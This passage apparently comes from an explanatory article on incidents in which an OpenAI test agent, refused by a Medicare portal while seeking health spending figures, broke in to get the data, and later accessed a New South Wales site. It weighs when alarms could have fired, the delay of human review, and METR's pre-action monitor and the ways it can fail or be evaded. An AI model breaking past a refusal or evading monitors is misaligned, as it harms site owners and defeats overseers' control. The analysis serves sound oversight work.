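A request for spending per person on skin medicines does not specify what an agent should do if the figures are not public. A list of permitted websites would not have settled this either, because the Medicare portal is open to the public and could reasonably have been on the list. A more useful rule would cover what the agent does on a site. It could allow the agent to read published files, use public search forms, and look for another public source after a refusal, but require it to stop and report if it finds none. A monitor could check most of this from the agent's requests and the replies it receives.

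Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task. If a test checked only the spending figure, an agent that had broken in to get it would receive full marks.

### When an alarm could have helped

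An alarm could have gone off when the agent sought non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, before it reached the Medicare portal. In hindsight this was the most promising moment, but no one can say how many other runs would have set off the same alarm that day. The next chance came when the portal refused the agent. The break-in happened around midday in California, so staff might have been available to respond, but if they took half an hour to read an alert and the agent needed only ten minutes, they would have been too late to stop it.

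A monitor that reviews each action before it runs avoids this delay. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has described one that pauses the run and asks a person to decide. According to The Indian Express, METR also found that it could fail if the action falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor or evades detection, or if the human reviewer wrongly approves the action.

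Even a daily search of the logs would have been too late to protect the portal, but OpenAI could have used it to discover the break-in weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unknown whether OpenAI would then have restricted its other agents in time.

Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC links this to how quickly OpenAI told New South Wales about the access to the state's website. OpenAI did so within 48 hours of discovering the access on 29 September, but the access had taken place in June.

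| Incident | From access to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| New South Wales website | At least 91 days | About 2 days |

OpenAI had become much faster at disclosing the incidents it found. We can't tell from the New South Wales case whether it had also become faster at finding them, because the access happened before the new alarm existed. Judging that requires incidents that began after the alarm was installed.
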